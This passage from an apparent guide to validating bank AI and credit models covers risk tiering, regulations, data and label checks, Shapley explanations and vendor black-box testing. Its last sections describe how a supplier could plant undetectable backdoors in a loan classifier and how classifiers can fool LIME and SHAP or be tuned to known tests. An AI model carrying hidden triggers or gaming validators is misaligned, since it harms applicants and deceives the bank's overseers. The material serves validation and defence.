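That exception should depend on evidence that the person's review is effective. A clerk who approves 400 payments an hour has nine seconds for each. As the previous section noted, only one in five banks uses tools to monitor whether human review works, so most have little basis for lowering a system's tier because of it.

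Limiting what a system can do is a more dependable way to lower its tier. If the bank lets the payment agent pay only known suppliers, up to $500 per payment and $20,000 a day, the most the bank can lose in a day falls from $16 million to $20,000, even though the agent's rules haven't changed.

The tier sets how sure the bank needs to be, and complexity mainly affects how much work it takes to become that sure. A validator might read all the payment agent's rules in a day and spend the remaining time testing it on damaged invoices. In the same number of hours, the validator could only estimate how often a language model fails.

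A harder objection is that tiering by consequences relies on a forecast of how a system will be used. The memo-writing system's low tier becomes wrong once the credit committee starts relying on its memos to decide on large loans. The system's owner, who describes its use, may also want a low tier because it means less work and an earlier launch, so validators should be able to overrule the owner's rating. In a newsletter for bankers, Sultan Meghji advises banks to write down their criteria before they classify anything, so that they can explain to an examiner why a chatbot is in a low tier and an underwriting model in a high one.

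### Depth, frequency and independence

Once a bank has assigned a system to a tier, it can set the checks for that system. The federal agencies leave the details to each bank, and the table gives one reasonable scheme.

| Tier | What to check | When | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Design, data, outputs, and behavior in rare or hostile cases | Before first use, every year, and after each material change | Validators with no stake in the launch |
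| Middle | Main uses and known weak points | Before first use, every two years, and after each material change | Validators, who may reuse the developers' tests after repeating a sample |
| Low | Whether the inventory entry is correct and the limits on use hold | On entry, and when the purpose or permissions change | The owner, with validators checking a sample |

An owner's check of a low-tier system is not independent, so it does not count as validation. Relying on it is a deliberate decision to use the validators' time elsewhere. The OCC gave US community banks some encouragement to make such decisions in 2025, when it told them that its guidance, then still the 2011 text, did not require them to validate models every year.

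A fixed validation schedule alone suits generative AI poorly. If a vendor updates its model every month, a system that passed in January may have changed eleven times by December. Morrison Foerster notes that the OCC's framework allows the scope, frequency and independence of checks to vary with how fast a system changes, how variable its answers are, and how much it relies on outside models. The bank then has to define in advance which changes are material. A new purpose or permission clearly is. For a vendor's update, the bank could rerun a fixed set of test cases and order a fuller review only if the results shift by more than an agreed amount.

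Meghji recommends putting high-tier AI through the bank's existing validation process rather than building a new one. Where the process does not fit, for instance because the bank did not train the underlying model, Meghji advises the bank to record the gap and the control that compensates for it. The advice is sensible if someone tests the control, since otherwise the bank may only be documenting a weakness it has come to accept.

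### British and European rules

The main UK text is SS1/23, a supervisory statement from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority. It took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its definition of a model is wider than the American one because the output may be qualitative as well as numerical, so text from a language model can qualify. The regulator also asks banks to consider applying relevant controls to important rule-based methods that are not models. Banks tier their models by both materiality and complexity, so complexity counts for more than it does in the OCC's framework.

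The EU's AI Act starts from how a system is used. It classes AI that evaluates individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, but not AI that detects financial fraud or produces credit scores for companies. A bank that builds its own high-risk score must manage the score's risks, document it, keep logs, test its accuracy and arrange human oversight. A bank that buys one has lighter duties, though it must still assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. The Act does not replace independent validation, because it lets the developer of a credit score assess its own compliance.

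These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone them to December 2, 2027, and a bank should confirm the date in force before it plans the work. *Op Risk Benchmarking* (2026), Risk.net's study of 61 banks, found the Act to be the main driver of banks' new AI risk frameworks, even far outside the EU.

The three systems from the tiering example fare very differently under these texts.

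| | Payment agent | Credit score | Memo writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance, 2026 | Outside | Covered | Outside, as generative AI |
| OCC examiner framework | Covered | Mostly left to the model risk guidance | Covered |
| UK SS1/23 | Probably not a model, but controls may apply | Covered | Probably covered |
| EU AI Act | Probably not AI, if people wrote all its rules | High-risk | AI, but not high-risk in this use |

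The payment agent, the most dangerous of the three, is outside the US guidance and probably outside the AI Act. A bank that builds its inventory from legal definitions could therefore miss the system that most needs checking.

### The dispute over excluding generative AI

Supporters of the American exclusion argue that the technology changes too fast for fixed guidance. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* points out that validation before launch works best when a model's behavior doesn't change. Vendors now update their models continually, and employees find uses the developers never planned. The columnist also warns that delay can be dangerous, citing Anthropic's Mythos, a model that finds real software vulnerabilities at machine speed. Attackers are probably using similar tools without validating them, so a bank that holds back its defensive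 AI for a long review may become less safe.

That argument is persuasive for cybersecurity but weaker for an agent that approves loans, where a three-month delay loses the bank some business but does not leave it open to attack. Rapid change is also a reason to revise guidance often, as the OCC intends to do with the framework it produced less than seven months after the exclusion. Because the April guidance is not binding, including generative AI would have restricted banks only modestly.

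Critics worry about systems that nobody owns. The American Banker column on unanswered questions notes that under the 2011 guidance, each model had an owner, an independent validator, performance thresholds and monitoring duties. The columnist accepts that the old rules fit language models poorly, but objects to removing them without a replacement. Chains of agents make the problem worse. Suppose one agent misreads an applicant's income, another correctly calculates a loan from the wrong figure, and a third correctly pays it out. Two of the three owners can show that their agent worked as designed, and none of them may be responsible for the loan as a whole. Risk.net's study gives some support to this worry. It found fragmented accountability for AI risk and a shortage of controls at most banks.

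Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need to regulate AI. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

ProSight's survey suggests that the exclusion matters less than either side implies. When 42% of respondents said they never validated their separately listed AI systems, the 2011 guidance was still in force. It had no exclusion for generative AI, so formal coverage had not been enough to get those systems validated. A bank can govern excluded systems by requiring each one to have a named owner and a risk tier before it goes live, whether or not it meets the definition of a model.

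## Validating machine-learning models that are hard to interpret

The bank built the 1,000-tree credit score itself, so the validator can see the code, the training data and every tree. The developers used gradient boosting, a method that adds trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors the earlier ones left. The finished model is too large to understand by reading it, so the validator has to rely mainly on testing.

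### Data, labels and replication

Testing starts with the data, because a fault there undermines every later result. One check is whether the bank knew the value of each input when the customer applied. For example, if an input counts phone calls between the bank and the customer, and the collections department adds its own calls to that count, the model learns to predict default partly from the consequences of default. It will perform very well on past loans but badly on new applicants, because the collections department has not called them yet.

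The labels, meaning the recorded outcomes the model learned from, need the same scrutiny. Say the bank's records show a 4% default rate. The validator draws 300 loans labeled as repaid, reads their payment histories, and finds that six of the borrowers had defaulted, perhaps because the bank sold their loans to a debt collector and closed the accounts. An error rate of 2% sounds small. If it holds for all the loans labeled as repaid, though, the true default rate is about 5.9%, and the labels miss almost a third of all defaults. (From 300 loans the error rate could be anything from about 0.7% to 4.3%, so the next step is a larger sample.)

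Outcome data are often incomplete, even in careful work. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) predicted credit card defaults from the credit bureau records of people who applied for a card in 2011 and 2012. The study was a joint project of FinRegLab, a US nonprofit research group, and researchers at Stanford University. The data did not show whether a default was on the card the person had applied for, so the researchers counted a default on any card. Of the 312,715 training records, 45% had no outcome because the applicants had been rejected and never had a loan to repay.

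The validator then rebuilds the model. Rerunning the developers' code with the same random seed should reproduce the scores almost exactly, and if it doesn't, the bank cannot be sure which model it is approving. But a rerun repeats any mistake in the code, so rewriting the data preparation code from the documentation alone is a stricter test. Differences between the two versions often come from a choice that nobody documented, such as recording a missing income as zero.

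Repeating simple arithmetic can also reveal discrepancies. Blattner and colleagues report 34,537 defaults among the 229,722 test borrowers with known outcomes, which gives their stated rate of 15.03%. The same division for the training data gives 12.7%, but they state 14.60%. A validator would ask why the two training rates differ, though the reason may be innocent, such as a different way of counting.

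Retraining the model with different random seeds shows which decisions depend on the seed. Suppose 20 versions are equally accurate overall, but 600 of 10,000 applicants pass under some versions and fail under others. Using only one version would leave those 600 loan decisions to chance, so the bank could average the scores from all 20 or send those cases to a loan officer.

### A simpler challenger

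A challenger is a second model that the validator builds to compare with the first. A natural choice here is the old fifteen-weight regression, refitted to the same loans. A common measure for the comparison is the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

In the FinRegLab study, a logistic regression on 44 inputs reached an AUC of 0.820, while boosted trees on 652 inputs reached 0.871. AUC is the share of pairs, each with one positive and one negative case, that a model ranks correctly, so the trees would rank about 51 more pairs correctly out of every 1,000. Because the trees also had far more inputs, part of the gain may come from the extra data and not from the type of model.

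A validator also has to check whether a difference in performance between two models is real. With 10,000 borrowers and about 400 defaults, an AUC near 0.85 has a standard error of roughly 0.012. Testing both models on the same borrowers makes the comparison more precise, but a gain of 0.005 would still be weak evidence that one model is better. A gain of 0.15 would be suspicious, and the validator would first look for an input like the phone calls.

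Individual disagreements are often more useful than the totals. The validator can read the files of the 50 applicants on whom the two models differ most. Some will show that the trees picked up a real pattern the regression missed, and others will reveal a data error that only the trees were flexible enough to learn.

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, suggests that developers justify a complex model by comparing it with challenger models in scenarios with very different inputs. This is a harder test than comparing the models on last year's loans, where a flexible model has its best chance of outperforming the challengers.

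A challenger model can be complex. US lenders also look for alternative models that produce smaller disparities between racial and other protected groups. Blattner and colleagues found that dropping the few inputs that contributed most to a disparity did little to improve fairness and made the model considerably less accurate. Automated methods that optimized for fairness and accuracy together produced much better compromises.

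### Segments and calibration

A model can be accurate on average but badly wrong for one group of borrowers. To find such groups, the validator subtracts the predicted probability of default from the outcome (1 for a default, 0 for repayment) for each loan, then fits a small decision tree to these errors. The tree splits borrowers into groups whose average errors differ most. Some findings will be due to chance, since testing 200 groups at the usual 5% significance level would produce about ten false alarms even if the model were sound for all of them. The validator therefore searches in the held-out loans from 2019 through 2022 and checks whether any finding holds for the 2023 borrowers.

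The confirmation is a test of calibration. A model is well calibrated if about 5% of the borrowers to whom it gives a 5% risk go on to default. Suppose the search points to the self-employed, and the 2023 loans look like this:

| Borrowers from 2023 | Number | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees, two years or more in the job | 7,200 | 216 | 190 | −1.8 |
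| Employees, less than two years | 2,000 | 140 | 145 | +0.4 |
| Self-employed | 800 | 44 | 80 | +5.6 |
| **All** | **10,000** | **400** | **415** | **+0.8** |

The self-employed defaulted almost twice as often as predicted, but the total looks fine because the model slightly overestimated defaults among long-serving employees. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 5.6 standard deviations, though a bad year for small businesses might. This kind of fault may not affect the AUC at all, because halving every prediction leaves the ranking unchanged.

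The same test applies to race and sex, which US lenders leave out of their models to comply with fair lending law. These models can still inadvertently favor some groups, as Coots, Bartlett and colleagues note in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of about 80,000 personal loans from a US fintech platform. Lenders often have no record of a borrower's race. Blattner and colleagues inferred it from names and addresses, which adds error.

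As with the regression, none of these tests covers the applicants the bank refused.

### Small changes to the inputs

Each tree checks only whether an input is above or below a threshold, so the score changes in steps. An applicant who earns $50,010 may get a noticeably different score from one who earns $49,990. To measure the effect, the validator can raise and lower every applicant's income by 1%, which is less than the rounding on many application forms, and count the decisions that change. Any cutoff has borderline cases, so the validator needs to compare this count with the regression's. If 3% of decisions change under the trees and 1% under the regression, the steps probably account for the difference.

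Full access allows a more thorough check. If each tree has at most three levels of splits, it contains up to seven thresholds, and 1,000 trees contain up to 7,000, an average of about 470 for each of fifteen inputs. The score cannot change between two neighboring thresholds, so the validator needs only about 470 predictions to draw the exact curve of one applicant's risk against one input. Repeating this for 2,000 applicants and all fifteen inputs takes about 14 million predictions, which a server can make in minutes. The method becomes impractical when several inputs change together, because fifteen inputs with 470 thresholds each allow around 10⁴⁰ combinations.

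The curves show where the model behaves implausibly, for instance where more debt lowers the predicted risk. Some of these patterns are legitimate. For example, a person with no debt may have no credit history, so a little debt can be a good sign. If a pattern has no such explanation, the developers can retrain the model with a monotonic constraint, which forces the predicted risk to move in only one direction as an input rises. One company in the FinRegLab study did this for 187 inputs.

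The validator has to keep related inputs consistent. If an applicant's debt is raised while income and the debt-to-income ratio stay the same, the inputs contradict each other and the model's output is of little use.

### Explaining a single decision

US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and the regulations discourage giving more than four. Many banks use Shapley values to find these reasons. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the model's inputs, or features, and the result is the difference between the model's prediction for one applicant and its average prediction. SHAP, the most popular software for this, approximates the values quickly.

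The Shapley value of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i. Here n is the total number of features, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the model's average prediction when only the features in S are known. The second bracket is the change in that average when feature i becomes known after the features in S. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orders of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

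For example, a model might have two features, income and credit utilization (the share of a credit limit that a person has used). Its predicted default rate for an applicant is 0.10 with neither feature known, 0.06 with income alone, 0.20 with utilization alone and 0.12 with both. The features can be added in two orders, so each order has a weight of one half.

| | Change if learned first | Change if learned second | Shapley value |
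|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.06 − 0.10 = −0.04 | 0.12 − 0.20 = −0.08 | −0.06 |
| Utilization | 0.20 − 0.10 = +0.10 | 0.12 − 0.06 = +0.06 | +0.08 |
| **Sum** | | | **+0.02** |

The two values add up to the difference between the applicant's 0.12 and the average of 0.10. If the bank rejects this applicant, the notice should name utilization, because income counted in the applicant's favor.

The formula requires 32,768 different sets for fifteen features. For the 652 features in the FinRegLab study, it would require about 10¹⁹⁶, so the software has to sample the sets or use the structure of the trees.

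### How explanations go wrong

The software treats a feature as unknown by replacing its value with values from a group of reference applicants, and the choice of group can change the answer. The example above used all applicants. Suppose the bank instead uses approved borrowers, whose average risk is 0.03. The prediction might then be 0.04 with income alone, 0.09 with utilization alone and still 0.12 with both. Income's Shapley value becomes +0.02 and utilization's +0.07. The applicant earns more than most applicants but less than most approved borrowers, so income, which counted in the person's favor before, is now a reason for rejection. Both answers are correct for their own reference group. Blattner and colleagues note that the US rules allow lenders to compare a rejected applicant with the average of all applicants or with those who only just passed, so two lenders could lawfully give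 the same person different reasons.

Correlated features cause a second problem. Card balance and utilization tend to rise together, and a boosted model can predict equally well by relying mainly on either one. Retraining the model with a new seed may switch which one it relies on. An importance ranking that is faithful to each version will then change between versions, and a fixed ranking will be wrong about one of them. The only other choice is to leave the two features unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no method can avoid this dilemma and formalizes the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. For boosted trees, it derives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the importance of two features with correlation ρ. At ρ = 0.9, one feature gets about five times as much credit as the other, even though the two are nearly interchangeable. Experiments led to a corrected formula,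 1/(1 − αρ²), which gives a smaller ratio when α is below 1.

A lender can address this by retraining the model with several different seeds and reporting features that keep swapping places in the ranking as one group, such as "borrowing on cards". The rejected applicant gets a less detailed reason, but it no longer depends on the seed.

Different methods also give conflicting explanations of the same model. The main alternative to SHAP is LIME, which generates slightly altered copies of an applicant's data, collects the model's predictions for them, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the explanations conflict. One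 data scientist recalled a loan denial where a bankruptcy counted toward the denial under one method and against it under another.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed, across different types of model. They also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists. In 86% of the responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favorite method, or did not know what to do. Some disagreement is expected because SHAP and LIME measure different things, so a validator should decide in advance which question the explanation has to answer. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to train models so that explanation methods agree more. Agreement makes rejection notices easier to write, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

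Explanations can also be rigged. SHAP and LIME both query the model with artificial applicants that often look unlike real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited this by building classifiers that discriminate against real people but switch to a harmless rule when they detect an artificial input, so that the explanation describes the harmless rule. One of their tests used COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. *SHLIME* (2025) reused that test to look for explanation methods that resist the attack. In a bank, a validator with full access can look for the switch in the code and compare pairs of real applicants who differ mainly in the suspect feature. The trick is much harder to rule out without access to the code.

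### What Shapley values cannot show

A rejected applicant often wants to know what to change, and a validator wants to know whether the model responds to a feature at all. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that Shapley values may be no better than guessing at answering either question.

A model with one feature shows why. Its Shapley value is the applicant's prediction minus the average prediction. If the average is 0.10 and the applicant's prediction is 0.12, the value is +0.02. The value would be the same whether the risk was rising steeply, falling steeply or flat at the applicant's position on the curve, so it doesn't show which direction to move.

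The theorem covers every method with two properties. One is completeness, which means that the contributions sum to the prediction minus the average. The other is linearity, which means that if a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each contribution depends only on that feature's own function. SHAP has both. Suppose someone uses such a method to choose between two accounts of how the model behaves near an applicant, for example that risk rises with income or that it falls. Let specificity be the chance of correctly keeping the first account when it is true, and sensitivity the chance of correctly rejecting it when the second is true. In the worst case over all the models considered:

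specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves the same, with 0.5 for each.

Because the worst case may seem unlikely, Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. In a family of very simple curves, the sign of the contribution gave the wrong direction for 25% to 50% of models. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only inputs similar to the applicant's, such as LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not reliably.

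The proof assumes a type of model that can reproduce any chain of straight lines exactly, as neural networks can. The loan model's boosted trees produce steps, so the theorem does not strictly cover them. But with enough steps they can approximate such a chain as closely as anyone likes, and the one-feature example applies to them in full.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by changing the feature many times and recording how the prediction changes. For ten features and a model that changes smoothly, they calculate that about 20,000 predictions would detect a meaningful response more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Boosted trees are not smooth, so that guarantee does not apply to them. However, a validator who can read the trees' thresholds can compute the exact response to one feature at a time, as the 470-step curve does.

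### Tests on lending models

The FinRegLab study is the most direct evidence on how explanation tools perform in lending. It tested tools from seven companies, and open-source versions, on the same models, although its data are old and the models were less polished than a bank's own. To study rejection notices, the researchers treated anyone with a predicted default risk above 10% as rejected, then used each tool to identify the four main drivers behind each of 3,000 rejections.

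They had no list of true reasons to check against, so they designed two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named features. If those features drove the rejection, the model should reject that applicant too. In the second, they improved the four features and counted how many rejected applicants would now pass. Four randomly chosen features served as the benchmark.

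| How the tool chose the four features | Neighbors accepted, complex models (lower is better) | Applicants who now pass, complex models (higher is better) | Neighbors accepted, logistic regression | Applicants who now pass, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

LIME did little better than chance on the complex models (boosted trees and a neural network). It did well on the regression, probably because a linear approximation suits a nearly linear model. A bank that tested LIME on its old regression would not have learned that it fails on the bank's new, complex model.

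A small choice in using SHAP, whether to consider the sign of the Shapley value, mattered almost as much. Tools that ranked features by size alone had 15% to 24% of neighbors accepted for the complex models. In the two-feature example, such a tool would list income as a driver of the rejection even though income lowered the risk. A validator can find this mistake in minutes by reading the code.

Tools that used the largest positive SHAP values agreed on an average of only 1.8 of the four features for the complex models, compared with 2.4 for the regression. Grouping features by the kind of information they held, such as loan balances or late payments, raised agreement on the complex models to 2.3.

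These results are more favorable to SHAP than those of Bilodeau and colleagues, partly because the test was easier. SHAP only had to identify features that matter more than random ones, not show how the prediction responds to each. Even with the best tool, changing the four features it identified got only 15% of rejected applicants past the complex models' threshold. A rejection notice based on SHAP can therefore be a fair description of the decision but poor advice for the applicant. In a separate test, companies proposed changes that an applicant could plausibly make within a year, and a few changes were often not enough for complex models.

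### Models built to be interpretable

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. An explanation that matched a model on every input would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and its users do not know which. Rudin also argued that interpretable models are not generally less accurate when the data consist of meaningful features, as credit data mostly do.

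The loan model could become readable with one change. If each tree may ask only one question, every tree concerns a single feature, and the validator can add up all the trees about income to get one income curve. The whole model is then fifteen curves:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Statisticians call this a generalized additive model. The validator can plot f₁ through f₁₅ on a few pages and question every bend in the curves. The model omits interactions, such as a short job history mattering more for someone with heavy debts, though developers can add terms for a few important pairs of variables.

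The FinRegLab study's results put a limit on how much accuracy is lost by making a model readable, although the study was not designed to measure this. Companies submitted six models of their own, including a boosted model with monotonic constraints and a 20-feature model designed for transparency. The six had AUCs from 0.844 to 0.871. The researchers did not reveal which score belonged to which model, but 0.871 was the highest of all the models, so neither of these two can have scored more than 0.027 below the best. This gives some support to Rudin, though a constrained model with 192 features is still much harder to read than fifteen curves.

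A bank can use its own loans to measure the cost of choosing the more readable model. Suppose the additive model would let through 420 defaults and the 1,000-tree model 400, at the same approval rate. At $7,200 per default, as in the earlier example, the 20 extra defaults would cost $144,000. The bank can compare that with the cost of explaining the complex model and investigating its odd behavior. The simple model may well be cheaper for a small lender, but a lender with a hundred times as many loans would lose an extra $14.4 million by using it.

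Interpretable models have limits too. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once, so a person can understand a model with 200 curves only one part at a time. Interpretability also doesn't correct bad labels or make up for applicants missing from the data.

### When a bank may use a model it cannot fully explain

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed model risk guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. Few mention explainability by name, but most imply it, for example by stating that validators should judge whether a model is conceptually sound. They also point out that models that are hard to explain tend to get higher risk ratings and therefore face stricter requirements, including some that call for an explanation.

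They generally recommend that banks use interpretable models for critical decisions, or at least apply good explanation methods to black boxes, probably several at once. They would allow exceptions for complex models that perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones, if the gap in explainability is limited. In return, the bank would accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and automatic circuit breakers that halt the model in extreme conditions. They are more cautious about models that set a bank's capital requirements, and suggest allowing these only for certain exposures or limiting how far they can lower the requirement.

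The proposal is not binding, and the American texts it reviewed are no longer in force. Its main difficulty is that one of its two conditions is easier to check than the other. A challenger test measures the gain in performance, but there is no agreed measure of how much of a model remains unexplained. Developers will present the performance figure, and a supervisor may find it hard to refuse an exception just because the other measurement is missing. The paper itself says that supervisors will need more training to understand the explanations that banks submit.

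The bank can also narrow the exception. If the 1,000-tree model clearly beats the additive model for employees but underestimates risk for the self-employed, the validator can approve it for employees only. Loan officers would decide the other applications, using the additive model as an aid, until the developers find out why 80 self-employed borrowers defaulted when the 1,000-tree model predicted 44.

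## Validating a vendor's model without seeing inside it

Suppose the bank replaces its own 1,000-tree model with a credit score bought from a vendor. The bank's systems send each application to the vendor and receive an estimated probability of default. With only black-box access, the validator can no longer rebuild the model, read a sample of its labels or look up the thresholds in its trees.

A bank's responsibility stays the same when it uses a vendor's model. In the April guidance, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies acknowledge that vendors may withhold code, data or methodology, but say the principles of model risk management "remain applicable". They call the validation of vendor products important and allow either the bank's staff or outsiders to do it. Validators should understand the model's design, conceptual soundness, development data and performance. The bank should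 also keep comparing the model's outputs with outcomes, and document and justify any changes made to fit the model to its business.

The agencies do not explain how a bank can understand development data that the vendor refuses to share. The 2011 text was more helpful. According to IBM's comparison of the two texts, it covered due diligence on vendors, alternative ways to validate a model when access to its code is limited, and tests against the bank's own outcomes. A validator can still use it as a checklist.

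### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out which tests an auditor can run with each kind of access to an AI system. The table applies its categories to the loan business.

| What the vendor provides | What the validator can test | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box) | Accuracy on the bank's own past loans, responses to changed inputs, and attacks that need only queries | Which part of the system produced an answer, and why |
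| Outputs with internal probabilities (one form of grey-box) | How close the pay-slip reader came to reporting a different income, and attacks guided by those probabilities | Most of the model's inner workings |
| Documents and training-data summaries (outside-the-box) | Whether the data cover the bank's kind of applicant, and whether the vendor's method and tests were sensible | Whether the documents describe the system now running |
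| Weights (white-box) | Internal mechanisms, stronger attacks, and retraining that may expose dormant behavior | Where the training data came from |
| On-site review (close to white-box) | Most of the same tests, run on the vendor's machines without copying the model | Whatever the vendor keeps out of the room |

A model's documents and its weights provide different information, so neither can replace the other. From the weights, a validator could find that the model predicts lower risk for borrowers with more debt, but not that the training records included no farmers.

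The validator can send the vendor the applications of the 10,000 borrowers from 2023 and compare the scores with what happened. With the scores and outcomes, the validator can measure calibration and AUC, search for badly scored groups and compare the model with a simpler challenger, all without access to the code. The results can mislead in two ways. The vendor may have trained its model on some of the same borrowers, so the validator needs to know when the training data end and should test on later loans. The vendor may also look up each applicant's credit file when it calculates the score. If it uses today's file for a 2023 application, the file may already show the default that the score should predict.

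How much further a validator needs to go is disputed. While lobbying over the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a middle position, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit but leaving open when auditors need more. It reasons that such access provides evidence about the actual system and works for any type of model.

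Google's argument is reasonable for average accuracy on a familiar population, where a validator can learn more about a credit score from 10,000 known outcomes than from its code. Testing is less reliable for finding rare failures. Casper and colleagues argue that testers cannot cover every possible input, so the results depend on which ones they think to try. They add that developers who know the tests can adjust the model's answers to those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. A validator should therefore keep some test cases secret from the vendor.

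### How much a clean test record proves

Some requirements have a clear pass or fail. For example, adding one missed payment to an application, with nothing else changed, should not lower the predicted risk. Suppose the validator makes this change to n applications and the model passes every time. What can the validator infer about the failure rate?

If the true failure rate is p, a single test passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

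(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system passes every test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 22% for 12 tests, 5% for 59 and 1% for 299. So twelve flawless examples in a sales presentation are consistent with a system that fails more than one time in five. A system that fails 5% of the time still has almost a 5% chance of passing all 59 tests, so a bank that tests many products this way will occasionally accept a bad one.

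A single failure in the 299 tests raises the bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. If the vendor fixes that case, the validator cannot drop it and report 298 tests with no failures, because the repaired model is a new model and needs new tests.

The formula also assumes the tests resemble real use. Suppose the score never fails for employees but fails for 30% of self-employed applicants, who make up 8% of the total. Its overall failure rate is 2.4%, yet 299 tests on employees alone would all pass. A random sample of 299 applications would include about 24 from self-employed people and would very probably expose the fault. But if all 24 passed, the upper bound on the failure rate for self-employed applicants would still be about 12%. A bank that wants a 1% bound for one group needs 299 passing tests on that group.

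Independence is just as easy to lose. A tester might create 300 tests by altering each of 12 real applications 25 times. If all the versions of an application tend to pass or fail together, they provide little more evidence than 12 tests would, and the bound is closer to 22% than to 1%.

Even a perfect random sample measures only how often the model fails on ordinary applications. A validator can learn little from it about the risk posed by someone who searches for an input that makes the model fail, or who already knows one.

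### Backdoors that tests cannot find

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key control a model's answer. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company could secretly tell rejected applicants, for a fee, how to get approved by making a small change to their details, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

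The first construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can compute a code that fits a particular message. Anyone can check the code with the matching public key, but producing a valid code without the secret key is computationally infeasible. The dishonest company adds a signature checker to the model. The checker treats part of each application as the message and some of the application's less important digits as the code. If the code fits, the checker returns the answer the company wants. Otherwise, the original model answers.

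Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a supplier can plant a backdoor in a model from any training procedure. A tester without the backdoor's key cannot feasibly find any input on which the altered model and the original differ, so the altered model does just as well on the bank's validation data. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of cryptography relies on the same assumption.

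A validator with the code might notice the signature checker, because this construction does not hide it. A second theorem covers validators who also have the weights and the training data. It applies to one kind of neural network with a single hidden layer, where the developer draws the first set of weights at random. The developer follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data but tampers with the random numbers. No efficient test can tell the resulting network from one made with untampered random numbers, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. A similar result for another network with one hidden layer assumes that the planted clique problem is hard. That problem is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden among randomly connected ones.

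*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the full-access results cover only single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution, and that one extension to arbitrary networks relies on a technique for disguising programs that is still impractical. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if an attacker plants a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned training examples, a defender with full access can reconstruct the hidden rule from as many labeled examples as the attacker used. Neither of these limits on undetectable backdoors helps the bank with its purchased score, because the bank has no access to the weights and no examples of the trigger.

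An auditor who reports "no backdoor" can therefore only mean that they looked for certain kinds and found none. The theorems do not show that backdoors are common, and an established vendor has a lot to lose by planting one, though that may not deter a single dishonest employee. The signature method also needs an input with room for a code, such as a long application with many free digits. A score based on a few rounded numbers may not have enough room.

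Goldwasser and colleagues discuss several defenses that do not require finding the backdoor. The vendor could prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training procedure, with random numbers it did not choose. This takes much more computing than ordinary training and does not suit a vendor that the bank hired for its expertise in designing the procedure. The bank could train the model further, but some backdoors survive this. It could also score several slightly altered copies of each application and average the results. This neutralizes triggers smaller than the alterations, but a vendor that knows about the defense can use a larger trigger.

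*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that black-box access is sometimes enough to remove a backdoor's effect. Whether this works depends on the true relation between inputs and outcomes, which the attacker does not control. A simple, related precaution is to round incomes and loan amounts before sending them to the vendor, which erases any backdoor trigger hidden in the last digits.

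### Whether the cryptographic results of 2026 change this

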